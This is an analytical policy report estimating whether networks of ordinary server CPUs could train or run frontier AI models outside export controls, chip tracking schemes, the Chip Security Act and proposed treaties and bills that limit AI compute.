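AI companies no longer publish how much compute they use to train their leading models, so the following example assumes 10²⁷ operations for a frontier model in 2026, twice Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 from 2025. The number of chips needed is proportional to this total.

Finishing in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, requires a sustained speed of 1.16 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A 6980P at its base clock peaks at 262 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 15 percent utilisation, close to what LineShine achieved, it delivers 39 trillion. The run therefore needs

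1.16 × 10²⁰ ÷ 3.9 × 10¹³ ≈ 2.9 million processors.

At 500 watts each, the processors alone draw about 1.5 gigawatts. LineShine as a whole draws about 35 percent more than its processors' rated power, and adding the same percentage here for memory and networking brings the total to 2 gigawatts.

For GPUs, the example uses Nvidia's GB200 racks, which have 72 GPUs each. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) gives 120 to 140 kilowatts for a rack and about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second for a GPU of this generation. The 8-bit figure implies about 2.25 quadrillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A utilisation of 40 percent is between the 23 and 55 percent that Zhang and colleagues list for large language-model runs on Nvidia's H100 and A100.

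| | Xeon 6980P | GPUs in GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed per chip | 262 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Utilisation | 15% | 40% |
| Chips needed for 100 days | 2.9 million | 129,000 |
| Power | 2.0 GW | 0.23 GW |
| Electricity used | 4.8 TWh | 0.56 TWh |
| Electricity cost at 10 cents per kWh | $480 million | $56 million |

Training on CPUs would take 23 times as many chips as training on GPUs and between eight and nine times as much power. Much of the difference comes from the assumed utilisation. If the Xeons also reached 40 percent, the run would take 1.1 million of them and about 0.75 gigawatts, which is still three times as much power as the GPUs would use. The gap could also be wider, because some developers now do part of their training with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which can nearly double a GPU's speed but which the AMX units in the 6980P don't support.

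The assumed 15 percent is also generous for a system of this size. The Xeons would fill about 1.5 million dual-processor servers, while LineShine's designers say their network can grow to 100,000 nodes. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 252 million tokens, or about 12,000 per node. The same batch would give each of the 1.5 million servers about 170 tokens. Larger batches would give each server more work between exchanges, but beyond a certain size, further increases do little to improve the model.

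The peak performance of 2.9 million 6980Ps equals that of about 780,000 H100s. That is a third of the estimated capacity of all the AMX Xeons in use, slightly more than the 30 percent that might be idle. A single frontier training run would therefore take up all the idle time on every AMX Xeon in the world for 100 days, even if the servers could communicate as well as the nodes of a supercomputer.

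LineShine would need more than 20 years for the run at its measured speed. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* estimates that xAI's Colossus GPU cluster would train at about 75 exaflops, almost 50 times as fast, even at LineShine's low utilisation.

### Training over ordinary networks

Some newer training methods need much less communication. The best known is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each worker, which can be one server or a whole cluster, receives a copy of the model and trains it alone on its own data for several hundred steps. It then calculates how much each parameter changed during the round. The workers average these changes, and a second optimizer applies the average to the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Every worker then receives the updated model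 for the next round.

With eight workers, DiLoCo matched ordinary synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. The models had at most 400 million parameters, so the experiment did not show that the method works for large ones.

Having the servers exchange results every 500 steps instead of after every step removes most of the delay in the 13-billion-parameter example. Each server computes for about four and a half hours, then spends seven minutes communicating over its 1-gigabit connection. It is computing more than 97 percent of the time, up from 7 percent. Slower processors spend a smaller share of their time communicating because they take longer to finish each round.

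In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 machines on three continents took part at once. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, twice as many as Fugaku-LLM. In 2026, participants who did not need to know or trust each other trained Covenant-72B over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, 16 times as many as Fugaku-LLM but about a two-thousandth of the frontier run above.

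These results all came from accelerators. INTELLECT-1's machines had eight H100s each, and no known run of similar size used CPUs to do the training. Memory is not the obstacle, since a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and many dual-processor servers have that much.

Speed is a bigger problem. An average server with two AMX Xeons has a 16-bit peak of about 205 trillion operations per second and would deliver about 31 trillion at 15 percent utilisation. Each of INTELLECT-1's 14 machines had eight H100s, which together deliver about 3,200 trillion at 40 percent utilisation. Replacing one machine would therefore take about 100 of these servers, and replacing all 14 would take more than 1,400. DiLoCo has mostly worked with small numbers of workers, and splitting the data among many more tends to make each round of training less effective.

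It would be more promising to treat each data centre as one worker. A hundred Xeon servers on a fast local network could train a shared copy of the model in the ordinary way and exchange updates with 13 similar groups elsewhere every few hours. The arithmetic doesn't rule this out for a model of INTELLECT-1's size, and many companies could afford 1,400 servers. With the same approach, a 100-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 3.7 million average servers, using roughly a third of the AMX Xeons in use today. In groups of a hundred, those servers would form 37,000 workers, compared with 14 in this example.

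## Chip tracking and on-chip controls for ordinary processors

Governments and chipmakers can track an AI chip after its sale in several ways, from export paperwork to software that reports the chip's location. These methods suit accelerators better than CPUs. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass, would require some form of tracking for exported AI chips, but a June 2026 text of the bill excludes CPUs by name. Server CPUs already have serial numbers, signing keys and updatable firmware that could support tracking, but their owners control most of these features.

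### Export records and serial numbers

The oldest tracking method is for exporters to record what they shipped, who bought it and which control-list entry applied, so that officials can check the invoices later. The weak point is the declared buyer, who may not be the final user. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) mentions the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate in December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

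CPUs have more successive owners. Intel marks its processors with batch and serial numbers, mainly for warranty claims, and can know which distributor or manufacturer received a particular Xeon. The manufacturer builds it into a server, and a reseller may then sell the server to a hospital. Intel doesn't normally learn of later sales.

Many processors are eventually resold. Large companies tend to replace servers after about five years, and refurbishers often resell the processors separately. The first Xeons with AMX, Intel's matrix engine, will reach that age in 2028. Resale can make accelerators hard to trace too, but an eight-GPU server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so officials have more reason to look for one than for a 32-core Xeon, which lists for about $2,000.

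Export classifications give officials little help in tracking matrix engines. Intel lists a Xeon with 128 AMX cores under 5A992.c, the same classification as a small processor without a matrix engine. To count the matrix engines shipped to a country, an official would need the model numbers on the invoices.

Inspectors would also have more machines to check. Reaching the limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule takes more than nine times as many servers if each has two Xeon 6980Ps instead of eight H100s.

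### The Chip Security Act

The bill's sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to detect smuggled AI chips. The text Congress published gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification for covered chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Congress Docket's *Various Measures*.

In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a further revision to the annual defence bill. It would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that companies export or move within or between foreign countries. Commerce could choose among several:

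- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable;
- location checks by timed signals;
- other methods that Commerce finds convincing.

Commerce could also keep a record of each product's location and current user, but it would not have to.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the committee's March version. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, points out that a company could move chips before a periodic audit if it knew the date, and argues that inspections should be random, as they are for nuclear material. The June text is weaker in one respect, because the final regulations "may include" a duty to report chips that fail a check, whereas the March version required them to include one.

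The bill's treatment of CPUs has also changed. The original Senate definition began with chips in 3A090 or 3A001.z, according to the text on GovInfo. PolicyRisk also lists two entries for computers, 4A090 and 4A003.z, in the House version. A Xeon 6980P would have needed tracking under this wording if the export controls cover CPUs. Even then, its classification might have mattered, because Intel has long listed Xeons under an encryption entry that PolicyRisk does not include.

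Huizenga's amendment adds the encryption heading 5A002.z and related ones, but excludes "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units", unless they are GPUs or similar products. This exclusion is the clearest statement about CPUs in any of these measures, but it would not take CPUs out of 3A090 itself. It suggests that the drafters were not sure every CPU fell outside the listed entries, though drafters also add such exclusions to reassure an industry.

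The exclusion is unclear in places. A package that combines a CPU and a GPU, such as AMD's MI300A, is probably a "similar product", but the act does not define the term. The exclusion also mentions processors but not the servers that contain them. Under another clause, the act does not direct Commerce to require tracking for computers not designed or marketed for "artificial intelligence datacenter use". An ordinary Xeon server would therefore fall outside this mandate, but this is less clear for one that its manufacturer advertises for running language models.

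A separate House bill on export licences, H.R. 6875, covers the chips in 3A090 and 4A090 and any other integrated circuit that meets certain performance thresholds, according to Congress Docket's *License requirement for exports of covered integrated circuits to countries of concern*. These match the TPP and density thresholds of 3A090, and the bill adds the bandwidth criteria that the government applied to Nvidia's H20 in 2025. A CPU could meet the bill's definition even if 3A090 did not cover CPUs.

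| Measure | Covered products | Xeon 6980P |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act as introduced, 2025 | 3A090, 3A001.z, 4A090, 4A003.z and similar entries | Only if the export controls cover CPUs |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related entries | Excluded by name |
| H.R. 6875 | 3A090, 4A090, or chips above set figures | Meets the figures, even at its base clock |

The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers were moving to put it and two other China-related export measures into the defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, agreed on 3 December. Faisal reported the next day that the final text could appear within days. The exclusion for CPUs could still change before then.

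### Location checks by timed signals

A timed signal can show roughly where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures the delay. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip and not another computer nearby. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the chip's location.

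Detours and busy networks lengthen the delay, so a quick reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. If a landmark in Malaysia gets a reply within a millisecond, the chip is not in China. A slow reply could mean that someone has moved the chip or that the connection is poor.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses signal delays and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is under 2 percent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. Voltgrid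 News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date and that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell one country from another in most places.

The chip industry has questioned whether such tracking works. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposed compulsory mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's November announcement is better evidence that basic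 location checks are practical for GPUs.

A Xeon could answer a timed signal too, since the method doesn't depend on what the chip calculates. Getting owners to install the software would be harder. Nvidia can require it as a condition of doing business, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join the programme to become official partners. But Intel sells through distributors to customers it may never deal with directly, and a customer who disliked the software could buy AMD's EPYCs or used Xeons instead.

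Officials would also have to decide how to treat chips that don't respond. Servers may be switched off, in storage or on a network without an internet connection. If 1 percent of the roughly 23 million AMX Xeons in use failed to respond on a given day, there would be 230,000 cases, nearly all with innocent explanations.

### Registries of large clusters

An alternative is to register sites instead of chips, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues suggested for AI compute. A GPU cluster is fairly easy to describe in a registry because it has a known number of accelerators, a fast network connecting them and racks that can draw more than 100 kilowatts each. Its owner probably bought it for AI.

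None of this holds for a data center full of CPUs. Suppose a registry covered every site with at least the peak speed of 10,000 H100s. Reaching that speed would take about 48,000 dual-processor servers with average AMX Xeons. A large cloud company could pass the threshold just by hosting websites and databases, so a regulator would learn little about AI from the entry. A company with 1,000 such servers would not appear in the registry at all.

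The same CPU servers can process payments during the day and run a language model at night, with no change in equipment. A registry could record the owner's stated use, but an inspector could not confirm it from the hardware, which would be the same either way.

### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

Cloud companies can check who their customers are before renting them computing power. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models. Identity also matters under the remote-access rule of November 2026, because the licence requirement depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters.

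Identity checks work equally well for CPUs and GPUs, at least for direct customers. When a reseller rents capacity and divides it among its own clients, the cloud company has a contract only with the reseller and relies on the reseller to check its clients' identities.

Finding out what customers are doing is harder. Someone who rents a thousand eight-GPU machines is very likely doing AI work, but a thousand CPU servers could be running an online shop. The size of an order still helps identify the largest training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 370,000 average dual-Xeon servers at 15 percent of their peak speed, and no provider would overlook such an order. But a run using as much compute as Fugaku-LLM, the 13-billion-parameter model from Japan, would need only about 110 servers for the same period.

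Providers could also measure how much a customer uses the matrix engine. Recent Xeons have a counter for the clock cycles in which the AMX unit is busy. But AMX has uses outside AI. Kouya, for example, tested it with a method that builds high-precision scientific arithmetic from many 8-bit multiplications. A language model running on an EPYC doesn't use a matrix engine at all, so this measurement would miss it. Even when AI was correctly detected, most of it would be fraud filters, translation tools and search rankings.

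Other signs are just as ambiguous. Training keeps many processors busy for weeks and causes regular bursts of network traffic, but a weather simulation can do the same. Providers could read a customer's memory to find out which is running, but this would break the promise of privacy on which their business depends. If the customer uses confidential computing, the memory is encrypted so that even the provider cannot read it.

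### Limits built into the chip

Some proposals would build limits on a chip's use into the chip itself. The chip might need a new digital licence every few months to keep running at full speed, or be unable to work with more than a certain number of other chips. Engineers call these controls hardware-enabled mechanisms, a term that also includes reporting features such as location checks.

A limit on cluster size makes some sense for GPUs with dedicated links between them. But CPUs communicate through ordinary network cards, which every web server needs and which often come from another manufacturer. The CPU has no simple way to distinguish training traffic from that of a database copying its records.

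An expiring licence for a whole CPU would be dangerous, because a failed renewal could shut down a hospital's records or a telephone network. If the licence covered only AMX, a failed renewal would do less damage, because the server would keep working. Most AI programs would run more slowly, although a program in the middle of an AMX calculation might crash.

Under the Intel On Demand programme, which began with fourth-generation Xeons, customers could buy licences to activate extra accelerators already on the chip. The programme shows that a Xeon can enforce a licence, but its customers were paying to gain features and so had good reason to cooperate. Intel sold its AMX Xeons with the matrix engine unlocked, so the programme also gives regulators no way to restrict the ones already in use.

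### The security features of server CPUs

In addition to the markings on the package, many server CPUs contain a unique number that privileged software can read. Operators of large data centres use it to match a faulty processor to its repair history. The number alone does not show where the processor is or who owns it, and firmware settings can make it unreadable.

A more powerful feature is remote attestation, which lets a customer check a distant server before trusting it with data. Intel offers it as part of TDX and AMD as part of SEV-SNP, their technologies for confidential computing. It works in four steps:

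1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software with which a protected virtual machine starts.
2. The customer sends a random number so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The server returns a signed report that contains the fingerprint, the random number and the processor's security version.
4. The customer checks the signature against certificates from Intel or AMD, and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

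A regulator could apparently use the same report to check the location of recent Xeons and EPYCs, possibly without new hardware. The report proves that a genuine processor is running certain software, and a program inside the protected machine could answer timed signals with a key that the report authenticates.

Attestation protects a customer from the owner of the server, and the customer already knows which program to expect. A regulator would usually see the fingerprint of a general operating system, which is the same whether the machine goes on to run a chatbot or payroll software. Each attestation report also covers only one virtual machine, so a company can prove that a particular server runs an approved program, but not that its other servers are free of AI work. A company that wants to hide AI work can also decline to produce a report.

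Chip makers also have less control over firmware than it appears. Only Intel can sign new microcode for a Xeon, but the server's owner decides which version to load at startup. Intel could release microcode that disabled AMX, as it once disabled a vector extension in its Alder Lake processors, but owners could keep the old version. If Intel combined the restriction with security fixes, some owners would go without the fixes to keep AMX.

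Operators can switch off AMX quite easily, and a cloud company can hide the matrix engine from a customer's virtual machine. It could therefore offer AMX only to customers whose identity it had checked. This seems the most practical control for CPUs, since it uses existing software and doesn't affect the rest of the server. However, the operator has to choose to use it and can reverse it at any time.

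Even a perfect switch for turning off AMX would mainly slow training and the processing of long prompts. A single user might notice no difference while the model generates its answer, because AMX adds little speed in that phase.

### Objections to tracking ordinary computers

In 1999 Intel gave an ordinary PC processor, the Pentium III, a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott because websites might use the number to track people, and Intel left it out of the next generation. Tracking server processors raises less concern about individuals' privacy, but their locations can reveal where a bank keeps its backups or which building houses a military system.

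Tracking software can itself become a target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers who found a flaw in it could locate or disable chips in sensitive American systems. Chipmakers sell the same products at home and abroad, so a flaw in exported chips may also exist in chips used in the United States. Ordinary processors have already had a similar problem. In 2017 Intel had to fix a flaw in its remote-management firmware that could let attackers take control of business computers over a network.

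Huizenga's amendment addresses part of this objection. It directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms, and it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, physical changes to hardware or tracking inside the United States. The clause covering those measures is only a rule for reading the act's instructions, so it doesn't quite prohibit them. It also can't guarantee that a chipmaker will write separate firmware for the American market.

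Foreign buyers may object to these features whatever the technical safeguards. The Semiconductor Industry Association says that unproven features could undermine trust in American chips. That risk would be greater for CPUs, because customers put them in nearly every kind of computer and can sometimes choose a supplier from another country. Supporters reply that smuggling also does harm. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the hearing with Huang that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. Taken literally, this would include every Xeon and EPYC, far more than the bill she supports would cover.

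A narrower scheme could avoid some of these problems. It might cover only exported CPUs above a certain TPP and accept an owner's inventory in place of tracking software. The four largest cloud companies own perhaps half of the AMX Xeons in use, so regular statements from them could account for those processors without changing any chip. The rest belong to very many smaller owners, and covering them would require most of the inspectors, paperwork and software, even though each owner has comparatively little computing power.

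## Does scattered CPU compute undermine compute governance?

Compute governance rests on the idea that a government that controls AI chips can control who builds and runs advanced AI. Ordinary servers would weaken that control if they could do the same work. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The stock of server CPUs that can do AI arithmetic is large.
2. These CPUs can do the AI work that governments want to limit.
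3. They lie outside the controls in practice.
4. Someone who wants to avoid the controls can gather enough of them.
5. Gathering them is easier than smuggling GPUs, renting them in the cloud or making accelerators at home.

The argument works only if all five are true of the same actor and the same task. A cloud company may own a million Xeons, for example, but have no reason to hide what it does with them.

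### Is the stock large enough to matter?

Intel's Xeon CPUs with AMX, its matrix engine, have a combined peak of about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. The best reason to worry about this total comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments must find existing AI chips as well as track new ones, and that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not just on their share of the total. Their draft lets an owner keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring, and the AMX Xeons add up to 150,000 times that amount.

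However, the Xeons have only about 7 percent as much computing power as the world's AI accelerators, and the percentage is falling. A few percent of extra computing power changes little in a race between countries, but the absolute amount matters under a treaty that holds everyone below a fixed limit.

### Can CPUs do the work that governments want to limit?

CPUs can certainly run models, even one as large as DeepSeek-R1, and Fugaku-LLM shows that they can train them too.

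CPUs are weakest at frontier training, the task that compute governance mainly targets. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 23 times as many Xeon 6980Ps as current GPUs, and eight to nine times as much power, even if the CPUs had a supercomputer's network.

### Are CPUs outside the controls?

American law does regulate server CPUs, so it is wrong to call them "unregulated". Exporters need a licence to sell almost any server CPU to the Chinese military, and the largest Xeons exceed the thresholds in 3A090.

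For civilian buyers of the typical AMX Xeon, the premise is close to true. With 40 cores at 2.5 GHz, the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,640. 3A090 would cover a chip with that score only if it had less than about 510 square millimetres of logic, and Xeons of this size have considerably more. The typical AMX Xeon would therefore stay outside 3A090 even if the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the rule covers CPUs. Officials also have few ways to follow a CPU after its sale, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act excludes CPUs by name.

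Export controls are only one kind of rule, however. Several proposed treaties and bills set limits that apply regardless of chip type.

### How a draft treaty would count CPUs

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an example of what countries could sign. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits AI training, monitors AI chips and restricts some research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

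The draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", which seems to exclude a Xeon, though the term may also include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. According to the draft, no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so it relies on a cluster's total capacity. It requires the coalition to monitor any cluster above the limit if the owner could configure the chips to train or run AI.

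The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, or a combined TPP of 253,184. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same task. The draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples, so it would cover LineShine, China's CPU-only machine.

An average server with two AMX Xeons has about a fifth of an H100's peak speed, so 77 such servers reach the limit. With two 6980Ps per server, it takes 31 servers at the base clock or 19 at the all-core turbo, and 19 would fit in a couple of racks. CPUs without a matrix engine also count toward the limit. About 290 of AMD's EPYC 9965s exceed it, although the American remote-access rule does not cover them.

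Read literally, the draft covers many ordinary data centres. About half of the AMX Xeons, enough for roughly 5.8 million servers, belong to owners other than the four largest cloud companies. If these servers were in groups of 200, there would be 29,000 sites to declare and inspect. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues.

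The authors probably don't want this. They set the limit at 16 because individuals rarely own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under another clause, countries should avoid keeping AI chips in the same building as other computer hardware, which makes no sense for a server whose only processor does both jobs. A second test, 1,280 gigabytes of "accelerator memory", would be stricter still if inspectors applied it to CPUs, because a single 6980P server can have 1,500 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

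The draft also limits training directly, whatever processor is used. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those above 10²², and bars developers from using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Fugaku-LLM, which took about 3 × 10²² operations to train, would have needed approval from American and Chinese inspectors. LineShine could pass the 10²⁴ cap in about a week at the speed its researchers measured.

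### How American bills would count them

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on "advanced AI", meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, and companies would then need a charter to build or sell such systems.

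A third part bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the ban covers possessing or funding such a system as well as developing or deploying it. None of these tests depends on the chip. A company that used 10²⁵ operations to train a model on Xeons would break the pause just as it would with GPUs, and someone who ran a banned model on an old server would still possess it.

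Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would not ban these systems but would require developers to let the Department of Energy test them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who refuse.

Two other bills deal with hardware. S. 5616, from the previous Congress, defined a "covered data center" by the peak capacity of the machines at one site, with a threshold of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second, according to the text on GovInfo. In March 2026, Sanders introduced S. 4214, a bill for a moratorium on new data centres. It would also forbid exports of hardware for AI data centres or large-scale training to countries without comparable rules. According to Legisletter, the hardware includes semiconductors, integrated circuits and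 whole computers. That could include a Xeon, but whether the ban applies depends on how the buyer plans to use it.

The table converts these limits into a number of average servers with two AMX Xeons each. For training limits, it shows how many servers would reach the limit in 100 days at 15 percent of peak speed.

| Measure | Limit | Average Xeon servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitored cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | 77 |
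| MIRI draft, training that needs approval | 10²² operations | 37 for 100 days |
| MIRI draft, further training of existing models | 10²³ operations | 370 for 100 days |
| MIRI draft, banned training | 10²⁴ operations | 3,700 for 100 days |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pause | 10²⁵ operations | 37,000 for 100 days |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ operations | 370,000 for 100 days |
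| S. 5616, covered data centre | 10²⁰ operations per second | 240,000, counting 8-bit operations |

A cap on training operations automatically covers CPUs, but enforcing it is harder because an official still has to find out that someone is training a model on them.

### Can anyone gather enough of them?

A few organisations already have enough of these CPUs for fairly large projects. The four largest cloud companies together own perhaps 12 million AMX Xeons, and a government could order its domestic cloud companies to set servers aside. Smaller buyers can rent, and a cloud provider would hardly notice a training run the size of Fugaku-LLM's.

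Anyone else would have difficulty because the remaining Xeons are scattered among hospitals, banks, shops and many other owners who need them for their own work. Perhaps 30 percent of the processors' time is spare, and it comes in small pieces on machines with different memory, software and network connections. Nobody has shown that such a collection can train a language model of even moderate size. Running a model is easier to organise because each server can answer its own requests, but whoever is in charge still needs access to the machines.

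### Is it easier than getting GPUs?

This is the weakest premise for training. One H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed does as much training as 13 average Xeon servers running at 15 percent, so a smuggled machine with eight H100s replaces about 100 servers. If those servers all used 32-core Xeons, the CPUs would list for around $430,000. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, so even with a 70 percent smuggling markup they would cost about as much as the CPUs alone. The CPU servers would also use roughly ten times as much electricity.

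Chinese companies can also still rent GPUs. The remote-access rule lets a data centre provide them with about 750 H100s without a licence. In 100 days, these could train a model using about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, not far below the 3.3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3. Doing the same training in the same time with CPUs would take almost 10,000 average servers.

China can also make accelerators, such as Huawei's. Chinese engineers built LineShine with a new processor rather than a collection of existing servers.

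CPUs do better in the comparison when the servers are already installed. Their owner has paid for them, needs nobody's permission to use them and attracts no attention by switching them on. The importance of this advantage varies widely with the situation.

### A state without advanced chips that wants to train a frontier model

China is the obvious example, although export controls have not cut it off completely. By the most generous estimate, Chinese owners have 24 percent of the world's AMX Xeons, enough for 2.8 million dual-processor servers. A frontier run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy all of those servers for about 130 days, and China's websites and banks could not use them during that time. If the run used only the spare 30 percent of their capacity, it would take more than 14 months. If China's share is 10 percent, which may be closer to the truth, the same run on spare capacity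 would take nearly three years.

These figures also assume that the servers could work together on a far larger scale than anyone has tried. Smuggling GPUs is a far better use of the state's effort, because one Nvidia GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs, does as much training as about 2,100 average Xeon servers. Scattered CPUs do not undermine controls on frontier training, though they could support a smaller run. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take around 12,000 servers for 100 days, but DeepSeek released that model in late 2024, and anyone can download it.

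### The same state running models at scale

A state that already has a model needs computing power to run it for companies, officials or the army. Servers running a model don't have to exchange much data. If China has 24 percent of the Xeons and 30 percent of their time is spare, those Xeons could process about 13 trillion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. That is between 3 and 9 percent of China's daily use, depending on which count of the tokens China uses is right. If China has 10 percent of the Xeons, the range is 1 to 4 percent. Including AMD's EPYCs might double these figures.

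CPUs could also contribute to training indirectly, because every request a CPU handles leaves an accelerator free for other work. If eight H100s reach half of their theoretical limit when generating text and 40 percent of their peak when processing prompts, they do the work of about 120 average Xeon servers running the 70B model. On the generous estimate, China's spare Xeons could free the equivalent of 57,000 H100s, which could contribute about 2 × 10²⁶ operations to training in 100 days.

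Training directly on the same Xeons would provide about the same amount, 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but only if someone connected hundreds of thousands of servers in many buildings. A sensible government would therefore use the CPUs to run small models and the accelerators to train. In 100 days, it would gain about a fifth of the compute for one frontier run, and it would gain that much only if it already had tens of thousands of accelerators running small models.

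Export controls on GPUs still work in this case, though less well than one would expect from a count of accelerators. Controls on CPUs would help little, because the servers are already in China.

### A party to a pause agreement that cheats

Scattered CPUs are most difficult to handle under a treaty like MIRI's, because its limits are so low that an ordinary company's servers can exceed them. A cheater could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP cap with 3,700 average servers in 100 days, and a large cloud company could find that many in one data centre.

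With hidden GPUs, the same run would need only about 290 H100s, which would cost about $9 million at 2025 prices and fit in a small room. But once governments have listed their AI chips, an undeclared H100 is itself evidence of cheating, while an undeclared Xeon server is not, because ordinary companies own them too. The cheater's 3,700 servers could also host websites before and after the run, so an inspector who came at those times would find a normal data centre.

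The draft forbids dividing a cluster into pieces below the limit, which is the simplest way to evade it. Owners may not split up chips to avoid declaring them, move small stocks between sites to defeat monitoring or network small stocks together to exceed the limit. With 76 servers per group, a cheater would need 49 groups exchanging updates over the internet for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run, and the draft would count them as one covered cluster. Detecting the groups would still depend on network traffic, electricity use or an informant.

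Counting CPUs would give the coalition tens of thousands of business sites to inspect, but excluding them would leave enough uncounted compute for banned training. A compromise would be to set a higher limit for CPUs, since they use less of their peak speed in training than GPUs do. About 206 average Xeon servers train as fast as 16 H100s, so the limit for CPUs could rise from 77 servers to around 200. This would exempt small companies, but many medium-sized ones would still be over the limit.

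Besides overseeing chips, the treaty's coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research the treaty restricts. Moving a large training program to Xeons would require some of these people, plus specialists in CPU software, and all of them would have to keep it secret.

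How much CPUs help a cheater also depends on the size of the violation. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is deliberately cautious, slightly below what developers used for strong models in 2025. CPUs make small violations easy to conceal but large ones only somewhat easier, because only a state or one of the biggest cloud companies could arrange a run of 10²⁶ operations on CPUs.

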